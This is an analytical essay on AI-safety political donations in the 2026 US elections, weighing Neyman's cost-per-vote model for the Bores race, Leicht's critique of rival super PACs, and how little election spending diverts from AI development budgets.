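Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model and thought its structure was reasonable. He gave most of the inputs ranges instead of single values, and the middle 50% of his results ranged from $36,000 to $380,000. Most of that spread came from the cost of a vote, for which he found little good evidence. One study of elections between 1990 and 2000 estimated it at $145, while an experiment with campaign mail implied a cost so low that he didn't believe it. Dickens called the allowance for provoked spending and the bonus for early money "completely made up", and suspected that the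 allowance was too small.

In April 2026 Neyman revised the estimate. A donation of $3,500 now bought a little over 0.01 percentage points, which puts one point at up to about $350,000. He gave three reasons for the change, and together they account for it almost exactly:

| Step | Adjustment | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising alone, October 2025 | $300,000 ÷ 1.6 | $190,000 |
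| First-day money counts for more | ÷ 2.5 | $75,000 |
| Industry spends more in response | × 10/9 | $85,000 |
| First-day bonus no longer applies, April 2026 | × 2.5 | $210,000 |
| Race closer than he had expected | ÷ 1.5 | $140,000 |
| More money in the race than he had expected | × 2.5 | $350,000 |

The last step is a problem for Eth's argument about falling returns. Across the whole country, falling returns favour the smaller network. But a famous race attracts donors on both sides, and by the time most of them give, each dollar does less. In October, Neyman thought $3,500 would buy about 12 votes, but by April he had lowered his estimate to five.

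### What the seat would be worth

Neyman's second question was how much good Bores would do in Congress. He estimated that electing him would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 1 in 5,000. He multiplied four numbers:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%

The 5% is how much Neyman thought the risk would fall if the American government's decisions on AI were generally wise instead of generally unwise. The 10% is Congress's share of that difference, since he considered the president and federal agencies much more important. The 2% is how much Bores would improve Congress's decisions on AI. The final factor of 2 accounts for what Bores might achieve outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary, which Neyman thought might be half of Bores's total effect.

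All four numbers are guesses. Voting records and advertising studies could improve Neyman's estimate of Bores's chances, but nobody has comparable data on how one legislator changes the risk of extinction. If each number could be off by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of 16. Neyman said the result depended on his own views about AI. A donor who thinks only a ban on the most advanced AI would help might use a much lower figure than 2%, because Bores presented safety rules as good for innovation.

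If these numbers are right, $85,000 reduces existential risk by two in a million. At the April price, the same reduction costs about $350,000. But Neyman also came to think a victory would be worth more than he had first estimated, partly because it would embarrass Leading the Future and partly because House Democrats would see Bores as their expert on AI.

To judge whether this was a good use of money, Neyman multiplied the cost of one percentage point by 100 and asked what else the resulting $8.5 million could buy. He thought supporting Bores was a much better use of money than technical safety research, because billionaires already funded the best of that research. Bores might also increase public funding for it by influencing federal spending bills, and Neyman estimated the expected gain at about $50 million a year.

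The comparison with training policy staff was closer. Neyman guessed that launching one more career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million would pay for about ten. He thought those ten people were probably worth much less than Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. At the April price, the comparable sum is $35 million, enough for at least 35 careers. If, for example, ten careers are worth a third of a seat, 35 are worth slightly more than a whole one. The revision could therefore reverse this comparison, unless the seat had also become more valuable.

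In December 2025, Neyman estimated that giving to Bores was about 25 times better than giving to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or about ten times better for donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover. The estimates differ because he thinks there is a 75% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 20% chance that the future then goes extremely well, so he places a high value on having competent and honest people in government. He estimated that one percentage point cost about $105,000 for most of late 2025. At the April price, the advantage would fall from ten times to about three if the seat's value stayed the same. In April, he still considered Bores the best donation available.

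He also feared that, because political donations are public, the Trump administration might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. He therefore advised donors with a realistic chance of a federal job to consider not donating, since a $7,000 donation would not be worth the safety movement losing a good official.

Some people who later supported Bores had distrusted this way of arguing. Tom Smith, who volunteered for the campaign, wrote of having long suspected people of taking numbers from "poorly-documented models". Neyman's model is at least well documented, so a sceptic can change any input and see how the result changes.

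### Moving money from research to advocacy

The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, made a broader case in 2025. Its series *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that the United States has three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio should be reversed. The Center had an interest in this conclusion, since the series opens by asking for donations to the Center.

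Its central claim is that the value of governance work is *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of the movement's ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy, so even excellent ideas achieve nothing if *P* is zero. A good technical safety method needs little promotion because engineers will adopt it to make their systems work. A law that restrains AI companies needs much more, because it has rich opponents and legislators barely have time to read about it.

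The Center illustrates this with a congressional staff member who works 3,000 hours a year. Dividing that time evenly among six policy areas, 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic leaves one hour a year for each proposal. Interruptions may cut that to 20 or 30 minutes, which isn't enough for someone who has never studied AI.

The formula supports a shift towards advocacy, but it doesn't by itself support reversing the ratio. If *Q* is the number of researchers and *P* the number of advocates in a group of 240 people, then 180 researchers and 60 advocates give a product of 10,800. An even split raises it to 14,400, but 60 researchers and 180 advocates return it to 10,800. The Center can justify going past an even split only with its further claim that researchers have already produced a stock of good proposals that nobody is promoting. If *Q* is already high and will stay high,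 most new money should go to advocacy.

Some people would rather wait until the movement has better proposals and more experienced advocates, because a clumsy campaign could create opposition. The Center replies that any serious bill will draw opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and Congress takes months to pass a bill, so a serious bill could not pass unnoticed. Advocates also learn mainly by practising. The Center estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 would not produce working regulations until about October 2027, and that having to build that support first might delay them until 2030.

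Election campaigns are a small part of the advocacy the Center wants. It wants every large lobbying group to be able to give money to friendly candidates, but most of its proposals are for people who meet legislators and their staff, make videos, organise events and train new advocates. A donor could accept its whole argument and hire lobbyists without paying for attack advertisements. The case for super PACs also depends on the claim that legislators who understand the danger will still avoid the subject until someone protects them from the industry's money.

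## The argument that political contests waste safety money

Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on AI politics, that creating a rival super PAC to protect legislators from attack advertisements over AI makes them more likely to avoid the issue. When two rich networks fight over the same seat, he says, other candidates learn to leave AI alone. He expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when those companies go public, and he wants them to spend some of the money on politics, but not through a few conspicuous groups on a few conspicuous races.

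### Why visible money attracts opposition

If a candidate endorsed by one network wins, that network gains an ally in Congress and a success to show other politicians. The rival network therefore has two reasons to stop the candidate, even if it cares little about the district. As a result, the networks end up in the same races, where they bid up the price of advertising. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the fight over Alex Bores.

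Leicht thinks the small number of safety groups makes this worse. If a few organisations with similar donors and opinions represent AI safety, their opponents can portray them as a single faction and raise money against it. He expects the opposition to grow as these groups spend more. The Tullock model predicts that an opponent who faces a much bigger budget will eventually give up, but it assumes a fixed set of players. In real politics, a famous fight can attract new donors.

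Counterspending also hurts the industry. Leading the Future's attack on Bores provoked much of the $18 million that safety groups spent to help him, about $12 million of which came from Public First Action, according to Encode. The industry then retreated, and by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. But the observers Sledge interviewed attributed this to public anger about AI, so it doesn't show that safety donors caused the retreat.

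Less conspicuous advocacy can provoke opponents too. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the technology industry group, traces Leading the Future to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him doubting that "any of this would have happened" without that support. If he is right, anyone who seriously tries to pass an AI law should expect the industry to spend against it, however carefully they arrange their donations.

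Someone who accepts the diversion argument would welcome the counterspending. But Leicht also thinks an opponent can derail a campaign for a fraction of the campaign's cost, which would mean an exchange ratio well below 1.

Leicht's evidence is the Bores race, where Leading the Future spent less than half as much as the safety side and Bores lost. One race is weak evidence, because in the Tullock model a side that spends $8 million against $18 million still wins 31% of the time. Rogelberg also reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Counting Bloomberg's money, the two sides spent about the same.

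Research on attack advertisements gives the claim some support. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (2025) found that negative ads worked better than positive ones in the primaries from 2000 to 2016, but that only candidates who were polling well lost support when attacked. If House primaries work the same way, attack ads may damage a front-runner at little cost but barely hurt an outsider. Bores was an outsider when the attacks began. A supporter at Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits.

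### Whether the fights silence politicians

Leicht says the two networks turn every race they enter into a race about AI, and that congressional leaders have responded by encouraging members not to take a position. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that none of the possible Democratic presidential contenders it asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause AI answered directly. But they may have had reasons unrelated to super PACs. A pause is a much larger commitment than a disclosure rule, and Axios describes the contenders as still struggling to work out their views on AI.

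Some Democrats blame politicians' fear of opposing the AI industry on the industry's money alone. In the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*, Senator Mark Kelly says corporate money has a chilling effect on both parties. Worried Democrats also point to what the crypto industry did to its opponents in 2024. If they are right, the fear would remain even if every safety donor stopped giving. Brad Carson told NOTUS that Public First wants candidates to know that the "Death Star" won't destroy them for raising questions about AI.

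Leaving the industry's threat unanswered would therefore also silence some legislators. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 legislators would support a safety law if they felt free to. If unopposed industry money would silence 80 of them and a noisy fight between two networks would silence 50, the fight frees 30 legislators, even though it looks like the reason 50 are silent. Leicht expects campaign professionals to make a version of this argument, saying that the Bores fight was better than letting Leading the Future gain a reputation like Fairshake's for ending careers. He answers that they should find a better method for the next election. In this example, a better method would have to leave fewer than 50 legislators silent.

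### Getting politicians to care before getting them elected

Leicht describes two stages of political spending. In the first, an advocacy group gets politicians to care about AI safety by finding a version of the argument that suits their existing views and showing them that they will have support if the industry attacks. In the second, the group spends money to help those politicians win. Leicht thinks that once a group has enough money for the first stage, most of any additional money goes to the second, where it buys much less. His example is Bores, who lost his primary despite the safety side's heavy spending, even though he was charismatic and few voters were paying attention to the race.

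He also accuses safety advocates of inconsistency. They predicted that Leading the Future would fail because politicians follow their voters once an issue becomes important enough. If that limits what the industry's money can do, it should also limit what safety money can do. Daniel Eth would answer that safety money supports what voters already want and only has to stop the industry's money from being decisive. That justifies giving a candidate enough to survive an attack, but it doesn't obviously justify outspending the attacker by more than two to one.

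The Bores race also shows how little winning a seat can achieve when both leading candidates hold similar views. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. If Lasher does 80% of what Bores would have done for AI safety, electing Bores would have gained only a fifth as much as it would have against an opponent who did nothing. Bores's supporters would reply that he has expertise Lasher lacks, so the figure could be well below 80%.

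Leicht would rather get many politicians to care than spend heavily to elect a few. He wants "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", meaning many separate organisations with different politics. A Republican who worries about national security might take advice from a group with no roots in the Democratic Party. A moderate who likes technology might accept a narrow law on the most advanced systems, but only if the people proposing it don't want to regulate everything else. A left-wing populist might want to hear about the dangers, but not from anyone with ties to an AI company. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so politicians from several of these camps would need to be able to defend an AI law to their own supporters.

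New groups need time to become credible in Washington. Leicht thinks they need senior staff with good reputations, tested messages and a record of some spending. He therefore advises future donors to begin before they have the money. They could list their top five priorities, find a few allies who agree, and promise to support candidates and super PACs that share those priorities. Foundations that already have money could look for founders and pay for early polling.

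Donors would have to give up some control, because experienced political staff don't take orders on tactics. The groups would also sometimes oppose one another. Leicht welcomes this, since nobody yet knows which safety policy is best. He contrasts it with the present coalition, in which a group linked to Public First ran ads against a congresswoman who had proposed trading preemption for federal safety rules.

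Leicht takes seriously the argument against splitting the money. On this view, Democrats will lead any effort to regulate AI, and they can't build a majority against unions and child-safety groups, so donors should back the one coalition that includes those groups. The Democrats' victory in November strengthens this argument, but they still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

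Leicht's plan could also backfire if the new groups aren't really independent. If journalists discovered that the same few hundred AI company employees were funding a dozen supposedly separate groups, the plan might cause more suspicion than one large super PAC that names its donors. Leicht thinks real disagreements among the groups would help answer this charge, but donors who all want the same law may find it hard to produce them.

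### How many votes the money buys

Political scientists have also found that campaigning changes few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaigns with nine of their own. In the last two months before a general election, contact from a campaign persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence. By then, most people have decided to vote for their usual party and have already heard the arguments.

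Earlier contact seemed to work better when researchers measured its effect immediately, moving votes by about two percentage points, but the effect was gone when they measured again later.

Campaigns had larger effects when voters could not simply follow their party. The average effect was 3.2 points in ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries. The figure for primaries comes from only seven estimates and is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4.

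Most of these experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, while super PACs spend heavily on television. Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a colleague studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 by comparing neighbouring counties that receive different local stations. Airing 100 more advertisements than an opponent raised a candidate's share of the vote by about 0.02 percentage points in presidential elections and 0.08 to 0.09 points in House elections. The researchers estimated that each additional vote cost about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects are small and fade quickly but can still matter in a close race.

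Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina, Stan reports. This was the largest AI-related campaign expenditure of the 2026 general election. At $200 a vote, it would buy 24,000 votes, enough to change the result only in a close race.

Online advertising may be cheaper, but its effects are hard to detect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no detectable change in turnout or views of the candidates. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they estimated that $1,000 of such advertising produced at most 30 net votes, which is at least $33 per vote. Because the advertisements cost so little, they may have been worth buying even if they produced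 far fewer votes than that.

Even in a primary, a big financial advantage doesn't guarantee a win. In 2022 the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was the main backer of Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon with ties to the effective altruism movement. Outside groups spent about $12.3 million supporting Flynn and $1.7 million supporting his main opponent, Andrea Salinas. Salinas won with about twice as many votes as Flynn.

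Money given early in a campaign may do more than money given later. The political scientist Adam Bonica found that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins a contested primary, partly because candidates who can't raise money drop out. Popular candidates also raise money more easily, so the money doesn't fully explain the pattern. Still, Bonica's finding fits Neyman's decision to count a first-day donation as worth 2.5 times a later one, and it suggests that the millions super PACs spend in a campaign's last weeks are a poor use of money.

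Small effects on votes weaken the case for fighting to win but not the diversion argument, because an advertisement costs the industry the same amount whether or not it persuades anyone.

### The cost of making enemies

Fights with AI companies might also reduce safety advocates' influence inside those companies. In 2022 Scott Alexander discussed why people who feared AI did not treat its developers the way environmentalists treat oil companies. Some of the people who feared AI had founded or funded the leading companies, and many worked there. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and Alexander worried that a hostile campaign would make them see safety advocates as a threat to their way of life.

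Alexander also worried that pressure works best on companies that care about criticism. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, a less careful company might overtake them. He asked whether it would be better for superintelligence to be built by OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates and acknowledged that a much longer delay could change the answer. If, for example, each extra year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points and a less careful developer raises it by ten, a delay that puts that developer ahead has to last more than three years to be worthwhile.

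Relations have changed much since then. OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, and Anthropic funds advocacy by that group's main rival. Safety donors who join the fight are therefore taking one side in a dispute among AI companies, and they can't avoid the dispute by staying out of politics. Safety advocates have also kept some influence inside the companies despite the political conflict. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the company's president began funding campaigns against AI safety candidates.

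A donor who sides with Anthropic but wants to slow every AI company, including Anthropic, is strengthening a coalition that may resist that slowdown.

Leicht made a related argument about the Trump administration before the midterms in *The Devil You Know*, which advised safety advocates to make a deal with the "tech right", the group of officials and investors around the White House adviser David Sacks. He thought a long fight would weaken both sides and hand AI policy to populists who understood the technology less and might restrict exports and slow the use of AI in the economy. He thought those policies would be a mistake, but granted that people who believe a general slowdown makes AI safer would disagree. Many people with a high p(doom) do believe that, so they might consider the outcome Leicht warns against worth the money.

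### What else the money could do

Critics who call a campaign a waste need to identify a better use for the money. Senior machine learning researchers at the leading companies mostly earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. With the $18 million that safety groups spent on Bores, a research organisation could pay 18 to 36 people those salaries for a year.

People disagree about whether technical research could absorb much more than that. In 2025 one of the largest funders gave $140 million to technical AI safety with only three people to assess the grants, and some observers think a shortage of grantmakers limits the field more than a shortage of money. To get around this, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two or three years, much of it on AI systems that do safety research themselves.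 If that is possible, the supply of human researchers would no longer limit how much the field could spend, and safety research would be a serious alternative use for any money spent on elections.

*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* lists other projects, such as rewards for AI systems that report misbehaviour by themselves or other systems, but proposes funding them after the best current opportunities have run out. A donor today should compare an election campaign with those current opportunities rather than the projects on this list.

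Some of the best alternatives are political too. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to review 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organisations. Dickens, who also rebuilt Neyman's model, concluded that funders were neglecting advocacy and communication that turn research into policy. Policy staff can draft laws, brief legislators and explain technical findings without attacking candidates. If Neyman's guess at the cost of launching a career in AI governance is right, $18 million would launch 18 to 36 such careers.

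Public communication could use far more money, since film studios and advertising agencies already know how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. It is also needed, because AI still ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research survey, despite having risen more than any other issue, Rogelberg reports. But money spent on communication can be wasted as easily as money spent on elections. *The AI Doc*, the field's biggest film so far, had an Oscar-winning director but earned about $713,000 in American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets.

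Tax rules also favour the alternatives. Americans can deduct gifts to research charities, but not gifts to super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups. A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar could give a charity $1.54 million for the same final cost as a $1 million gift to a super PAC. For that donor, the campaign has to do 54% more good per dollar to match the charity. On the other hand, many foundations can't fund 501(c)(4) groups, so if individuals avoid politics, institutions can't easily replace their money.

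### How funders judged the Center for AI Policy

Funders had faced a similar choice before the super PACs arrived. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. In two years, it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills, and written a model law that would have required licences for advanced AI. Its staff admitted that they could not show how much any of this had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

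The Center caused some of its own problems. It hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles, and lost two members of its founding team early after disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders blamed these failings more than any general hostility to advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder, had supported the Center more than once.

Many funders set a high standard for advocacy for two reasons. They thought a weak group might use up the little time that congressional staff have for AI. They also feared that advocacy could do lasting harm, for example by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or helping to pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. Poor research, by contrast, usually just wastes money. Both worries apply more strongly to a super PAC, which is more visible than a staff briefing and often has to choose a party.

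The Center's supporters replied that AI was becoming a partisan issue anyway, and that careful advocates might slow the process. They also thought funders' backgrounds played a part, since the major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience. A rough 2025 estimate put direct advocacy at 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, though the true share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%. In 2026 safety groups spent nearly $20 million on one House primary.

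This history partly explains the concentration of money that Leicht criticises. He writes that by the time Anthropic wanted to pay for political work, only a few established groups had experienced political staff. Earlier funders had avoided advocacy because it was risky, so later donors had few places to send their money, and much of it went to the most visible fight of the year.

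## Whether election spending takes money from AI development

The 2026 elections took almost no money away from AI development. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports from Molly White's tracker. Four large technology companies planned to invest that much every 56 minutes that year. Most of the industry's political money also came from private fortunes, and little of it would probably have gone into building AI otherwise.

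The $79 million leaves out state races, nonprofits' issue ads, and donations that nobody spent, such as the $20 million or so that Leading the Future still had after the election. The diversion argument should count unspent donations, because donors can't invest money in AI once they have given it away. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts instead of spending, and found that AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups by September.

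Some larger totals cover more than AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts super PAC spending by the two industries at $250 million, which suggests that crypto accounted for about two thirds of it. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) refers to hundreds of millions of dollars from technology companies and their executives, who had many reasons to give besides AI.

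### Whose money it was

Four people gave $75 million of Leading the Future's disclosed money. A third of that came from Greg and Anna Brockman's own fortune. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but the company is worth close to $1 trillion and doesn't need his money to buy chips. Even if he sold OpenAI shares to fund the gift, the buyer's money went to him, not to the company. So probably almost none of the money would otherwise have gone into building AI.

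The money might well have gone to another political cause. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Brockman also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC in 2025.

Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the Brockmans had originally promised Leading the Future $50 million. By the start of October 2026, Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second half. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes him calling it "so much of a distraction". Because the money was his own, withholding it did not add $25 million to OpenAI's budget for building AI, and his complaint was about attention.

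Some people in Washington doubt that OpenAI is as separate from Leading the Future as it says. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the network, and the director of the network's nonprofit called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denies having given any money. The dispute matters for judging whose views the network represents, but it affects the argument that election spending takes money from AI development only if OpenAI did contribute.

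Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the other $50 million. Their venture capital firm mostly invests money that pension funds, universities and wealthy families have committed in advance, and a gift from a founder's own account doesn't reduce those commitments. Founders usually put some of their own money into their funds too, so the gifts could have displaced a little investment. Suppose a tenth of the $50 million would have gone into the firm's funds, the funds would have put 40% of that into AI, and a quarter of the AI money would have gone to companies developing more capable models. The gifts would then have displaced $500,000 of investment in those companies, or 1% of the amount given.

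Everyone else gave the network's committees less than $6 million. Very little of the money came from young AI companies that are short of cash, which might have to cut research to make a political donation.

Meta set up its own super PACs, mainly for state races, and funded them with company money. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend about $65 million on them that year. The same accounts pay for Meta's data centres, so the share taken from AI development is probably higher than for the Brockmans' gift. But $65 million is less than 0.05% of what Meta planned to invest in 2026, and the company would probably accept slightly lower profits rather than cancel part of a data centre over so small a sum.

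On the other side, Anthropic, itself an AI developer, gave Public First Action $40 million of company money. Someone who fears every AI company could count this as money diverted from building AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $40 million would cover about nine hours of that spending. The money might otherwise have gone to Anthropic's safety research, in which case diverting it did nothing to slow AI.

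Public First began as a response to Leading the Future, the industry's network, so Leading the Future probably drew more money out of a leading AI developer than safety donors drew out of OpenAI.

Anthropic had supplied only a quarter of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave more than $2 million to the group's bipartisan super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios. This was the employees' own money, so it would probably otherwise have gone to savings, personal spending or charity, including AI safety charities, rather than to chips for their employers.

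Some campaign money goes to AI developers, because Alphabet and Meta sell political advertising on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. If the two networks spent a fifth of their $79 million on those platforms, the companies received almost $16 million, some of it from safety donors who would not otherwise have paid them anything.

Industry donors also expect their political money to help AI companies grow. If Leading the Future's advertisements for candidates who support data centres help a developer win approval a few months sooner, the spending speeds up AI development. The displaced share doesn't capture this effect, because it measures only how donors would otherwise have used the money.

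### From dollars to minutes

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) lists what the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures total $740 billion, or about $1.4 million a minute. At that rate, the four companies would spend $79 million in about 56 minutes.

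That calculation assumes that every political dollar came out of AI development and that progress slows in exact proportion to spending. A more general formula drops both assumptions:

delay = (*D* × *s* × *r*) ÷ *S*

*D* is what the opponent spends on politics, *s* is the displaced share, and *S* is what the industry spends on AI per minute, day or year. *r* is the percentage by which progress slows when spending falls by 1%, so if progress slows by half a percent, *r* is 0.5.

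Suppose an industry spends $100 billion a year on AI and a political fight takes $1 billion of it. That is 1% of a year's spending, or 3.65 days' worth. If *r* is 0.5, the industry reaches each later milestone about 1.8 days late.

The 56-minute estimate also includes money from both sides. Leading the Future spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June and about $10 million on the general election, so the industry's share was perhaps $40 million. If a tenth of that would otherwise have gone into AI development and *r* is 0.5, the delay is 85 seconds.

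| Money counted | Amount | *s* | *r* | Compared with | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' super PAC spending on Congress | $79 million | 100% | 1 | Four companies' capital spending | 56 minutes |
| Industry's part, with lower guesses for *s* and *r* | $40 million | 10% | 0.5 | Four companies' capital spending | 85 seconds |
| Gifts counted by Campaign Legal Center | $180 million | 100% | 1 | Four companies' capital spending | 2 hours |
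| Meta's planned state spending | $65 million | 100% | 1 | Meta's capital spending | 4 hours |
| Anthropic's gifts | $40 million | 100% | 1 | Anthropic's computing costs | 9 hours |

The last two rows are delays at a single company, and its rivals would keep working in the meantime.

By the same formula, industry would have to spend about $2 billion on politics to slow the four companies by one day, even if every dollar came out of AI development and *r* were 1. If only a tenth of the spending came out of AI development and *r* were 0.5, industry would have to spend about $40 billion, eight times what Americans spent on the 2018 elections. At an exchange ratio of 1, safety donors would have to spend the same amount.

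### What the capital figure leaves out

Capital spending is only a rough measure of what companies spend on making AI more capable. The $740 billion covers data centres, chips and other infrastructure, including Amazon's warehouses. Many of the data centres store files, stream videos or run existing AI models for customers. Several of the figures are the top of a planned range. If the companies invested 10% less, the 56 minutes would become 62.

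The total leaves out researchers' salaries, electricity and everything spent in China. It also leaves out smaller American companies and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. SpaceX planned to invest up to $88 billion, and including it reduces the 56 minutes to 50. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the larger companies, so adding their bills would count some chips twice.

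If only a quarter of the $740 billion went towards more capable AI and all $79 million came out of that quarter, the delay would be almost four hours. But a company can also save money by spending less on warehouses and video storage. If it cuts everything in proportion, only a quarter of the $79 million comes out of AI development, and the delay is 56 minutes again. A smaller figure for AI spending therefore makes the delay longer only if political spending reduces the AI development budget by a larger percentage than the rest of the company's budget.

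The diversion argument also weakens as AI spending grows. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. At that rate, $79 million would cover 42 minutes of spending.

### How much progress depends on money

A company that has to save a little money usually drops its least promising projects, so a 1% cut should slow progress by less than 1%. Progress depends on ideas as well as chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that better algorithms have contributed more than any other factor to recent growth in AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen the company's internal figures. The public can't easily check his claim because Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed.

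Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an idea of how quickly better software can make up for missing chips. It estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same level of capability. A company with 10% less compute than it planned could therefore wait for software to improve by the same amount. If software improves at a steady rate, the wait in years is:

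ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.059

That is about three weeks. The $79 million is roughly 0.01% of the four companies' capital spending, and the same formula gives a wait of 31 minutes, compared with 56 minutes in the simple calculation.

The wait would be longer if the lost money also slowed the research that improves the software. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. On that assumption, a company with fewer chips has less compute for training and also discovers fewer ways to use it well.

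Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two resources combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company has 10% less research compute and the same amount of labour, its software improves about 4.6% more slowly, so *r* is a little under a half. But labour includes work by AI systems, which run on compute too. If AI systems did all the research, a 10% cut in compute would also cut labour by 10%, and software progress would slow by the full 10%. So *r* should move closer to 1 as AI takes over more research.

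Tadepalli concludes that the formula favours rules that restrict research compute. A 10% cut in that compute would be proportionally hundreds of times as large as the $79 million, and companies couldn't offset it by borrowing.

Political spending looks much larger when compared with the cost of a single training run. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. The AI super PACs spent more than half that amount on congressional races.

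A company can pay for a large political fight without canceling a training run, even if the fight costs the industry about as much as a new model. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter, $140 million covers only about 31 hours of computing, so the final training run is a small part of the computing bill. Most of the rest goes to serving customers and running experiments, and the company could pay for the fight by running slightly fewer experiments.

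### When money is tight

A one-off cost slows a company only if it can't raise more money, and raising money became harder in the autumn of 2026. Of the five companies Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Some were looking to borrow or raise more money. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending.

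This makes the diversion argument somewhat stronger. Spending $65 million on politics barely affects the other plans of a company with plenty of cash, but a company that has to borrow pays interest on the extra money, about $4 million a year at 6%. If lenders won't lend more than a fixed amount, every dollar spent on politics is a dollar less for something else.

But even a hard limit on borrowing can't raise the estimate above 56 minutes, because that figure already assumes that all the election money would otherwise have gone to AI development. Tighter financing could raise a realistic estimate from about a minute towards an hour. It matters mainly for political money that comes from companies, though, and most of Leading the Future's came from individuals.

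Lobbying does use company money, and lobbying budgets are larger than the super PACs' spending. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent $10 million or more. At that rate, the four companies spend more than $100 million over a two-year election cycle, not counting state lobbying or the trade groups they fund.

The four companies lobby on taxes, privacy, competition law and much else, and would do most of it even if nobody were worried about AI. Safety advocates can take credit only for the extra lobbying they provoke. Suppose an AI safety bill makes the industry hire ten more lobbyists, each costing $500,000 a year. The total is $5 million a year, an amount the four companies together invest in less than four minutes.

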